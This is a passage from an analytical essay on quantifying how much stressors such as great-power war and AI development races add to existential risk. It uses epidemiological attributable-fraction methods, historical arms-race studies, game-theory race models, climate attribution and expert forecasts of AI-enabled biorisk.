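We can also use Levin's formula to calculate the risk ratio from the fraction, if we know how likely war is. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) puts the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%. If the 65 futures in 100 without such a conflict have a risk of 15%, and the average over all 100 is 16.7%, the 35 with one must have an average risk of 19.8%. The risk ratio is 19.8% divided by 15%, or about 1.3.

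That is a modest ratio for an event that could be on the scale of the world wars. Someone who thinks such a war would double existential risk, and who accepts the 35%, should put the attributable fraction at 26%. The table gives the risk ratio implied by other combinations:

| Chance of war | If war accounts for 5% of existential risk | If 10% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
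| 35% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.4 |

The table is a check on consistency, not evidence about war. People often have separate intuitions about how likely a war is, how much it would raise the risk and how much of the total risk it accounts for, but any two of these determine the third.

The ratio of 1.3 also seems less modest given Ord's other figures. He puts the risk from AI beyond human control at one in ten, well over half of his total. If war had no effect on that risk, the whole 1.7 points would have to come from the other risks, and war would have to nearly double them, from about 5% to 9.8%.

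The two sources cover slightly different periods, but this has little effect on the risk ratio. Ord's century runs to about 2120, and extending the 35% to that date at a constant yearly rate gives a 42% chance of war and an implied ratio that is still about 1.3. The uncertainty in Ord's numbers is far larger. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online discussion, raises the question of whether they imply more precision than he could justify. If total risk were one in 60 and war still accounted for a tenth of it, the risk ratio would be unchanged, but war would contribute only 0.17 percentage points.

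A larger difficulty is that Ord counted more than war. He attributed the tenth to "the current levels of threat of great power war", and his button would prevent cold wars as well as hot ones. He expected the benefit to come from more international cooperation and less building of weapons. Both would make a difference in centuries when no war broke out. The calculation above treats all 65 futures without a war as free of the stressor, although many of them would contain years of hostility and rearmament. Here is one invented way to divide the same total:

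| Relations between the great powers | Chance | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| War | 35% | 18.5% |
| Hostile peace | 45% | 16% |
| Secure peace | 20% | 15% |

Total risk is again 16.7%, and moving every future to secure peace again removes a tenth of it. But an analyst who compared the futures containing a war with all the others would find an average risk of 15.7% in the others. That gives a risk ratio of about 1.2 and an attributable fraction of 6%. The other 4% of total risk comes from hostility that never leads to war. So the ratio of 1.3 is best read as what Ord's estimate would imply if all the harm came from war itself. If some of the harm comes from the threat of war, either war must be less than 1.3 times as dangerous as peace, or Ord's estimate of a tenth is too low.

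### Catastrophes caused and catastrophes hastened

Suppose that two states race to build more powerful AI, and in 2070 one of them loses control of a system that kills everyone. Without the race, a careless company would have made the same mistake in 2095. The race caused humanity's extinction in the sense that everyone died in 2070 because of it, but it made no difference to whether humanity would survive to 2120.

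In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued that the word "attributable" hid this ambiguity, and they separated the excess fraction from the etiologic fraction. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain the difference using individual cases. Without the exposure, an excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study, while an etiologic case would not have occurred *when it did*. Every excess case is also etiologic, but some etiologic cases would have occurred later in the study anyway. The catastrophe of 2070 is etiologic but not excess in a study that runs to 2120, and would be both in a study that stopped in 2080.

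The attributable fraction defined at the start of this section is the excess fraction, because it compares probabilities at the end of a period. Those probabilities alone don't determine the etiologic fraction. Suppose 20 of 100 futures with a race end in catastrophe, and 15 of the same 100 would have done so without it. If the race prevents no catastrophes, 5 of these futures would have avoided catastrophe without it. The race might have no influence on the other 15 catastrophes, or it might bring all of them forward. The excess fraction is 25% either way, but the etiologic fraction could be anything from 25% to 100%.

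The gap between the two fractions depends on how easily something else could have produced the same result. Gatto and Campbell calculate it for diseases with several complete sets of causes, using ingredients that are each present in 40% of people. The same arithmetic applies to the race. Suppose a race ends in catastrophe if it coincides with AI that nobody can control, and such AI exists in 40% of the futures with a race. A deadly engineered pathogen and a failure to contain it, each with a 40% chance, would together cause a separate catastrophe. All three conditions hold in 6.4% of these futures. If the race always causes its catastrophe first, it does so in 40% of them, but removing the race would prevent a catastrophe in only 33.6%, because the pathogen would still cause one in the remaining 6.4%.

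If the pathogen is replaced with a careless company that would deploy the same uncontrollable AI, the overlap rises to 16% of futures, because both routes need that AI and only one further condition has to hold. Removing the race would then prevent a catastrophe in only 24% of futures. This case seems closer to the real situation, since commercial competition could create much of the haste that military competition creates now. If companies would certainly have built and deployed the same AI within the period, the excess fraction for the race would be zero even though the race caused every one of these catastrophes. Gatto and Campbell warn that this kind of redundancy can make a true cause of disease appear not to be a cause.

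Which fraction to use depends on the purpose. Hastening a catastrophe by 25 years would matter enormously to the people who lost those years. But existential risk researchers care mainly about the permanent loss of humanity's future, and by that standard causing a catastrophe that would never otherwise have happened is far worse. The excess fraction measures that loss more closely. It also accounts for the value of delay. If people would have used the extra 25 years to learn how to control AI, the company's mistake would not have happened in 2095, so the catastrophe of 2070 counts as an excess case.

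The excess fraction is also a net figure. A race could prevent some catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, so a difference of 5 futures might be 8 catastrophes caused minus 3 prevented. If the race prevents more catastrophes than it causes, the fraction is negative. A small negative value is easy to interpret, but Webster points out that a large one is not. If total risk were 2% with some safeguard in place and 10% without it, the attributable fraction of the safeguard would be minus 400%. It is clearer to divide by the higher risk and say that the safeguard prevents 80% of it.

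### The effect of the period

The excess fraction can change drastically with the choice of period because it compares totals at the end of the period. Suppose a stressor doubles the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.4%, and both rates stay constant. The probability of a catastrophe within T years is one minus the probability of surviving all T years. That is 1 − 0.996^T with the stressor and 1 − 0.998^T without it.

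| Period | Risk with the stressor | Risk without it | Difference in points | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 50% |
| 100 years | 33.0% | 18.1% | 14.9 | 45% |
| 300 years | 70.0% | 45.2% | 24.8 | 35% |
| 1,000 years | 98.2% | 86.5% | 11.7 | 12% |

The stressor is equally dangerous in every row. Its excess fraction falls because, over a long enough period, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain with or without it. The longer the period, the more of the catastrophes it causes would have happened later anyway. On average, the catastrophe arrives after 250 years with the stressor and 500 years without it.

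If the stressor's extra 0.2% acts independently of the other dangers, it causes half of all catastrophes, whenever they happen. The etiologic fraction is therefore 50% in every row, and the gap between 50% and 12% in the last row consists of catastrophes that the stressor only hastened. Greenland and Robins also defined a third measure, the incidence-density fraction, which compares rates per year and is 50% here for any period. Reporting the yearly rates as well as the fraction for a century lets readers calculate the fraction for any period.

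Epidemiologists can often ignore the problem because most diseases are rare over the length of a study. Webster found that the fraction barely changed with age for most diseases, though the approximation could fail from around age 80 in people with strong risk factors. Ord's estimate of one in six is still low enough for the approximation to hold reasonably well. If the rates are constant over the century, his tenth corresponds to about 11% of the yearly risk. If the same rates continued for 1,000 years, the excess fraction would be only 4%.

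Constant rates for 1,000 years are unrealistic. Ord thinks the present level of danger can't last, because humanity will either reduce it or suffer an existential catastrophe. The stressor's long-run share of the risk therefore depends heavily on what happens after it has gone. Suppose the doubled rate lasts for one century. If the yearly risk then returns to 0.2% and stays there, the excess fraction over 1,000 years is about 3%. If the yearly risk instead falls to zero, the fraction stays at 45% however long the period, because humanity would have survived indefinitely in the futures where the stressor made the difference. So an estimate for a single century can greatly overstate a stressor's long-run importance, unless surviving that century makes people much safer afterwards.

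### Reducing a stressor without removing it

Few policies remove a stressor completely. The potential impact fraction is the share of total risk that disappears when the stressor becomes less common but does not vanish. If its probability falls from p to q and the risk ratio stays the same:

potential impact fraction = (p − q)(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose that diplomacy lowers the chance of great-power war from 35% to 28%. With the risk ratio implied by Ord's estimate of one tenth, total existential risk falls from 16.7% to 16.3%, a relative reduction of 2%. Diplomacy prevents a fifth of the wars, so it removes a fifth of the existential risk due to war. It should not be credited with the full 10% reduction, which would require making war impossible.

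The formula also applies when a stressor becomes more likely. Ord wrote in *The Precipice*, before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, that a great-power war this decade seemed almost unthinkable. If the chance of great-power war over the century were 45% instead of 35%, and such a war were no more dangerous, total risk would rise to 17.1% and the attributable fraction of war would rise from a tenth to an eighth.

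This fraction is usually more suitable than the attributable fraction for estimating what AI adds to a stressor. In the earlier example, AI raised the chance of a serious arms race from 40% to 50%. The arms race accounted for 6% of total existential risk, but lowering its probability back to 40% would remove only 1.25% of the total.

Webster gives a more general version, which the World Health Organization uses. It compares the average risk under the actual distribution of exposure with the average under any other distribution. It therefore allows for several levels of a stressor and shows how the result depends on what replaces the wars that diplomacy prevents. In the division of futures into war, hostile peace and secure peace, preventing a fifth of the wars removes only 1% of existential risk if hostile peace replaces them, and about 1.5% if secure peace does.

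The effect on risk also depends on which wars the diplomats prevent. Suppose that 28 of the 35 wars would be limited ones, with an existential risk of 16%, and that the other 7 would be all-out wars, with a risk of 34.8%. The average risk for all 35 is still 19.8%, compared with 15% without war, and war still accounts for a tenth of the total risk. Preventing any 7 of these wars reduces the chance of war from 35% to 28%, but preventing 7 limited wars would remove about 0.4% of the total risk, while preventing the 7 all-out wars would remove about 8%.

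## Estimating from history whether arms races lead to war

Levin's formula turns a risk ratio into an attributable fraction, but the ratios used so far were either invented or worked backwards from Ord's guess. Researchers have estimated the ratio for one link in the chain, from arms races to war, using historical records that go back to 1816. The first well-known estimate was about 19, and later ones were much lower.

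### From 19 to about 3

The political scientist Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars if they followed an arms race. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two growth rates so that the result would be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

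Critics objected to both Wallace's measure and the way he counted cases. Because the measure multiplied the two sides' growth rates, it could be high when only one side was racing. A pair growing at 20% and 2% scored about the same as a pair in which both grew at 6.3%. Wallace had also split the World Wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was already six years old. Pairs from the same war are not independent evidence that arms races lead to war, just as twenty guests who get food poisoning at one dinner are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about its cause.

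Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983) repeated the analysis with a different measure of arms races and different rules for counting disputes, and the relationship almost vanished. About a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and nearly 77% of the wars were not preceded by one. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a positive and statistically significant relationship every time, even after excluding the pairs of countries whose disputes were part of the World Wars. The table gives one comparison from each researcher. The last column applies Levin's formula, assuming that arms races cause the whole difference.

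| Researcher | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Risk ratio | Share of wars due to races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 84% |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 | 12% |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 31% |

Chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the one Diehl found. Sample applied Diehl's measure of an arms race to a larger set of disputes and found a difference that chance would rarely produce.

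Sample also found that the follow-up period in the earlier studies was too short. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without a war were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. Medical researchers would make the same mistake if they counted patients as healthy because they were well when they left the hospital.

### Races that never led to a dispute

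All three researchers looked only at disputes, so their data left out any arms races that had frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Including those races could reverse the result. Suppose that 100 pairs of rival states are in arms races and 100 are not. The racing pairs have 20 disputes, of which 6 become wars, while the other pairs have 60 disputes, of which 9 become wars. A dispute is twice as likely to become a war if the pair is in a race (30% against 15%), but the racing pairs fight fewer wars.

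Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, so they found no sign of deterrence that a study of disputes alone would have missed.

But arms races were also rare. By the same measure, only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed one. Even if races had caused all 13, preventing the races would have avoided only 16% of the wars. If a race triples the risk of war, the figure is about 11%. These percentages give a border war the same weight as a world war, although the largest wars matter most for existential risk.

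The pattern may also have changed after 1945. A later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002), found that buildups made escalation more likely between two major states and between two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. It found no pattern of escalation among major states after the Second World War. This might be because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. But major states have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that the data could hardly reveal a pattern even if there were one.

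Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years, mostly in this later period. They found that higher military spending had no significant effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12% rise in spending went with a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later, relative to the average. Countries tend to arm when they expect trouble, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so Benmelech and Monteiro think the true effect is at least this favourable. They also linked the same rise in spending to 1.8% more battle deaths a year, and fewer but bloodier wars could be worse for humanity's survival. But their results are weak evidence about arms races, because most of the conflicts were civil wars and one country can raise its spending without anyone racing against it.

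### Tension that causes both the race and the war

States rarely start arms races with countries they trust. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to determine whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link would be spurious if hostility between states led to both, and the race itself had no effect on the chance of war.

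Tension confounded the earlier comparison of futures with and without a war, and it can distort the ratio for arms races even more. In this invented example, relations are again tense in 50 of 100 futures and calm in the other 50:

| | Tense futures | Calm futures |
|---|---|---|
| Number with an arms race | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Existential risk with a race | 20% | 6% |
| Existential risk without a race | 16% | 5% |

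The average risk is 17.2% in the 50 futures with a race and 7.2% in the 50 without one, a ratio of 2.4. But a race multiplies the risk by only 1.25 in tense futures and 1.2 in calm ones. The overall ratio is higher mostly because 40 of the 50 futures with a race are tense.

If someone started a race in all 100 futures without changing how tense any of them was, the average risk would be 13%. If they prevented every race instead, it would be 10.5%. The causal risk ratio is therefore 1.24, and preventing races would remove 14% of total existential risk. An analyst who overlooked the tension would put that share at 41%.

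The ratio of 2.4 comes from conditioning, or selecting the futures that have a race, and the ratio of 1.24 comes from intervening to change only the race. Ord's two questions about great-power war differed in the same way, since one was about knowing that it would not happen and the other about preventing it. Forecasters can easily mix up the two when they make a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens.

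Whether researchers should adjust for tension depends on whether tension causes races or results from them. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but races begin by chance in half of all futures, and a race raises the probability of tension from 20% to 80%. Tension is then one of the ways a race does harm. Preventing a race would reduce the risk from 17.2% to 7.2%, so the correct causal ratio is 2.4. Because the counts are the same in both versions, no statistical method could determine from them alone which is true.

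Senese and Vasquez (2005), in *Assessing the Steps to War*, defend a theory closer to the second version. In their theory, two states quarrel over territory, then form alliances, have repeated disputes and arm against each other, and each step makes war more likely. Senese and Vasquez call these steps risk factors. If arming also makes the next dispute more likely, then adjusting for the number of disputes removes part of the effect of arming from the estimate.

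Studies that take rivalry into account have reached different conclusions. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found that arms races were associated with war particularly in "locked-in" rivalries, those with a long record of disputes. Sample (2012) found that buildups substantially raised the chance of war in disputes both inside and outside rivalries. Gibler and colleagues tested whether hostility alone explained the link by modeling the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate processes, and still found that arms races were associated with both. Rivalry therefore probably explains some of the link between arms races and war, but not all of it.

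### Is the link causal?

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to arms races, just as epidemiologists could not randomly assign people to smoke. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, though he did not treat them as a checklist that could settle the question. Three are especially relevant to arms races: whether the supposed cause came first, whether different studies agree, and whether there is a plausible mechanism.

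In these studies, researchers counted only buildups that came before the wars, but that order doesn't show that the buildups caused them. States may have armed because they expected a war that would have happened anyway. Sample (2018) concluded in *Anticipating War?* that states do anticipate wars, at least over territory, but make their final preparations after their relations have deteriorated over a long time. So even if states expected war, earlier buildups could still have affected those relations.

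Most studies since Diehl's have found a positive association, but they analyse many of the same wars, often from the same database. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of smoking in Britain and Japan, which follow different people. Any peculiarity of the history between 1816 and 1945 could affect all the arms race studies. The data on major states after 1945 come closest to a new test, and they show no pattern that would confirm the earlier results.

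Arms races could plausibly lead to war in several ways. If neither government can tell whether the other is arming to attack or to defend, each may respond to the other's buildup with its own, and both become more afraid. A government that expects to fall behind may also attack while it still has a chance of winning. But a plausible mechanism may be absent from a particular case. In an interview published by the Army War College, the historian Hew Strachan argues that the naval race between Britain and Germany did not itself produce their war in 1914. Germany was planning a war on land, and Britain entered because Germany invaded Belgium. The second mechanism fits the competition between armies better, since German generals feared that Russia would soon become too strong to defeat.

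Before 1945, arms races probably made disputes somewhat more likely to lead to war. The better comparisons give ratios of about 2 or 3, but some of that must be due to factors that cause both arms races and war, such as hostility, so a causal ratio between 1 and 2 is a reasonable guess. For great powers with nuclear weapons, the historical record barely constrains the ratio, which might even be below 1.

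### An AI race can do harm without a war

Suppose that an AI race multiplies the chance of a great-power war this century by 1.5, from 30% to 45%. By the earlier figures based on Ord's estimate, such a war raises existential risk from 15% to 19.8%. The race would add about 0.7 percentage points to existential risk by making war more likely. It would add just as much without a war if it raised the risk from AI beyond human control from 10% to 10.7%.

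This second route has no counterpart in the historical data. An AI that nobody can control might cause a catastrophe as soon as its developers ran it, whereas battleships do little harm in port. Such an AI becomes more likely if racing states neglect safety and refuse to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes further dangers. A race would encourage secrecy, tempt programmers to loosen restraints, and leave less time to work out how to make AI pursue its developers' aims. Officials who could not bear to lose might accept a risk of more than 10% that nobody could control the resulting AI.

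The competitors may also be companies. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that a race between a state and a large technology company could lead to the same neglect of safety, although it would be unlikely to cause armed conflict. An index of military spending like Wallace's could miss such a race completely. Someone estimating the effect of an AI race can therefore take a cautious range from history for the risk of war, but needs another source for the risk from neglected safety, which researchers have mostly studied with game theory.

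### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

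A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows its own or anyone else's capability. They all choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε increases its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team is then better off by e. The reduction therefore gains the team εse/µ. It costs ε/n, which is the additional chance of a disaster multiplied by the chance that this team wins. The teams have no reason to cut further when the gain equals the cost, which happens when s = µ/(en). The result is:

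probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en

If µ is 1, two teams with the maximum enmity run a 50% risk of disaster, and five such teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A larger µ also reduces the risk, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. If µ is 2 and two teams have the maximum enmity, there is no risk when neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take chances to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it would be safest if nobody knew how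 capable any team was.

The model shows which conditions make a race more dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate an attributable fraction because it assumes that the race causes all of the danger. In the model, any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution and run no risk. In reality, a careful developer without competitors might still lose control of its AI, and an estimate of the race's contribution has to subtract that risk.

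### Models with a risk that remains without the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does include such a baseline. It considers three companies developing AI, from a system that can automate AI programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits how much of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. The race would then account for about 95% of the risk.

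That share depends heavily on numbers that Gan assumed. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The effect of delay also depends on assumptions. In the main version, safety research has more time to catch up when companies go slower. But if danger came at a constant rate from having advanced AI in use, and none came from rapid jumps in capability, slower development would only prolong the exposure and increase the risk.

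Gan separates two reasons why companies go too fast. They want the commercial prize for arriving first, and they bear only part of the danger their speed creates. Each reason's share of the gap depends on which one is removed first. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the prize if the risk from racing is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. In the model, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because the companies would still race. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

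Openness also has a different role in Gan's model. If every company published its advances at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found, because the teams in their model learn who is ahead without sharing the advances themselves.

### Whether restraint changes what a rival does

Models of AI races disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it does not. If a disaster would destroy both sides no matter who built the AI, a country suffers the same damage whether it goes first or lets its rival do so, and only the wish to win affects its choice. This assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway.

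*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that requirement. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.) The paper argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they appear, so restraint could be in a country's own interest. Advocates of racing, by contrast, often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

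*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop. In this model, either view can be right, depending on the level of danger. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back together are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. A single risk ratio for "the AI race" would then be hard to interpret, because a small change in trust could start or end the race without any change in the technology.

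*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about how people respond to a rival's restraint. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

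Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the full analyses of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence that falling behind made people reckless was weaker, since the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

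These results give some support to the claim that restraint can be contagious, but Fernández Domingos and Han found them in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed. Each player's unsafe choices also endangered only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. And every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much more dangerously people behave because they are racing. Measuring that would require some participants to develop the same technology with no opponent.

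## Estimating from models and expert forecasts

The historical record gives a rough range for the link from arms races to war, but none for the danger that racing developers neglect safety. Anyone estimating a stressor's effect still needs the risk with and without it, and has to get both from a model or from people's judgement. Climate scientists faced the same problem with extreme weather, because nobody can observe the summers Earth would have had without warming.

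### The European heatwave of 2003

The summer of 2003 was probably Europe's hottest in at least five centuries, and unusually many people died of the heat in France, Germany and Italy. It is hard to say whether greenhouse gases caused it, because almost any such summer might have happened by chance in an unwarmed climate. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, asked instead how much human activity had raised its probability. They used a measure that climate scientists had adapted from epidemiology, the fraction of attributable risk:

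FAR = 1 − P0/P1

P1 is the probability of the event in the actual climate, and P0 is its probability in a climate without human influence. The fraction calculated from them is what epidemiologists call the attributable fraction.

Stott and colleagues defined the event as a summer in which the average temperature across much of Europe was more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Since 1851, only the summer of 2003 had been that hot. They used a climate model to estimate how often such summers would occur with and without human influence. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk, which means a FAR of at least 50%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives their average FAR as 75%, equivalent to a fourfold increase in risk. It also notes that Stott and colleagues assumed warming had raised average temperatures without making summers more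 variable. Greater variability would have made extreme summers even more likely.

### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) uses an example to distinguish two meanings of "cause", necessary and sufficient. Someone fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits a stranger a kilometre away. The shot was a necessary cause of the injury, because the stranger would have been unharmed without it, but it was far from sufficient, because a shot fired at random from that distance almost never hits anyone.

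They give each meaning a probability. The probability of necessary causation (PN) applies when the cause and the event have both happened, and is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) applies when neither has happened, and is the chance that the cause would have produced the event. If nothing else influences both the cause and the event, and the cause never prevents the event, then:

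PN = 1 − P0/P1

PS = 1 − (1 − P1)/(1 − P0)

Hannart and colleagues suppose that a summer like 2003 comes once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it. PN is then 90% and PS is 0.7%. Emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave, but they were far from sufficient to cause one in that particular year. If the event is instead defined as at least one such summer in 200 years, its probability rises from about 15% without human influence to 80% with it, and PN and PS are both roughly 80%.

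PN is the quantity that matters in court. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a Californian case about breast implants in which the court required evidence of a doubled risk, because PN then reaches 50% and the implants are more likely than not to have caused the plaintiff's illness. No one could assign liability after human extinction, so PS deserves at least as much attention here. By the earlier figures based on Ord's estimate, existential risk is 19.8% with a great-power war and 15% without one, so PN is 24%. PS is about 6%, which means that if a war broke out in a future that would otherwise have had neither a war nor a catastrophe, it would cause an existential catastrophe about one time in seventeen. If wars sometimes prevent catastrophes, Hannart and colleagues' results imply that both figures are minimums.

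### What a model of society lacks

Climate models are built on physical laws, and scientists can check them against more than a century of weather records. Scientists also set the greenhouse gas level in each simulation, so no confounder can affect both the gases and the weather, and comparing simulations with different levels estimates the effect of an intervention. They can run the same century many times.

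Even so, Hannart and colleagues say that computing costs usually limit researchers to between 10 and 100 runs, too few to count events that happen once in 1,250 years. Researchers therefore have to assume a mathematical form for the extremes.

In a game-theory model of an AI race, a modeller can remove the race and leave everything else unchanged, so there is no confounding inside the model. But nobody has equations for how frightened officials behave that are comparable to the equations for how air moves, and there is no record of past AI races to test the models against. Running such a model more times would only show more precisely what its assumptions imply.

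Plenty of data would not remove every difficulty either. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, trained several machine-learning models on 17,910 days of Californian wildfires and used them to estimate how climate change had affected each day's chance of extreme growth. The models were about equally good at predicting which fires would grow. Yet on 67% of the days with extreme growth, their estimates differed on whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. Averaged over all the fires, the estimates agreed in direction and nearly in size, but an existential catastrophe is a single event, so this kind of averaging isn't possible. The models were also less reliable in simulated climates that differed more from the one they were trained on. Estimates of the risk in a world without geopolitical rivalry could be unreliable for the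 same reason if they are based on today's world.

### Asking forecasters to suppose something

When no model is good enough, researchers can ask people to estimate both probabilities. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for AI and biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The same kind of question would work for a social stressor, although AI that helps people make pathogens isn't one, because it leads directly to a hazard.

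The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% when they supposed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The risk ratio is therefore 5, and the attributable fraction is 1 − 0.3/1.5, or 80%.

The 0.3% was the experts' overall forecast, so it already included some chance that AI would reach that level in time. That calculation treats it as the risk without the capability. If the experts put the chance at 10%, the risk without the capability would have to be 0.17% for the average to be 0.3%, and the ratio would be 9 instead of 5. A researcher can avoid the problem by also asking experts for the risk if AI does not reach the threshold.

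Medians can also produce a ratio that few of the forecasters believe. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Risk at present | Risk with the AI capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| B | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 |
| C | 1.5% | 3% | 2 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2 |

Dividing one median by the other gives 5, although two of the three forecasters expect the risk only to double. It is better to calculate each forecaster's ratio first and then take the median of those ratios.

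The experts also forecast how safeguards would change the risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. By these forecasts, the safeguards would remove 68% of the risk without making AI any less capable. The 68% is more useful to a government than the 80%, because it estimates the effect of a policy that the government could adopt.

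### After the condition came true

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts stood by their conditional forecasts, they should have raised their estimates of the yearly risk from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

A second survey provides a partial check. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and some members may not have known about o3's result. Forecasters may also find an AI passing a written test more alarming when they imagine it than after it happens. Anyone using a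 conditional forecast has to consider that the forecasters might not give the estimate they predicted once the condition is met.

Parry and colleagues also had a rare opportunity to test forecasts of AI's effect against a world with AI and a world without it. Active Site, a nonprofit organization, had randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work for eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted the share of each group that would complete all three main tasks:

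| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

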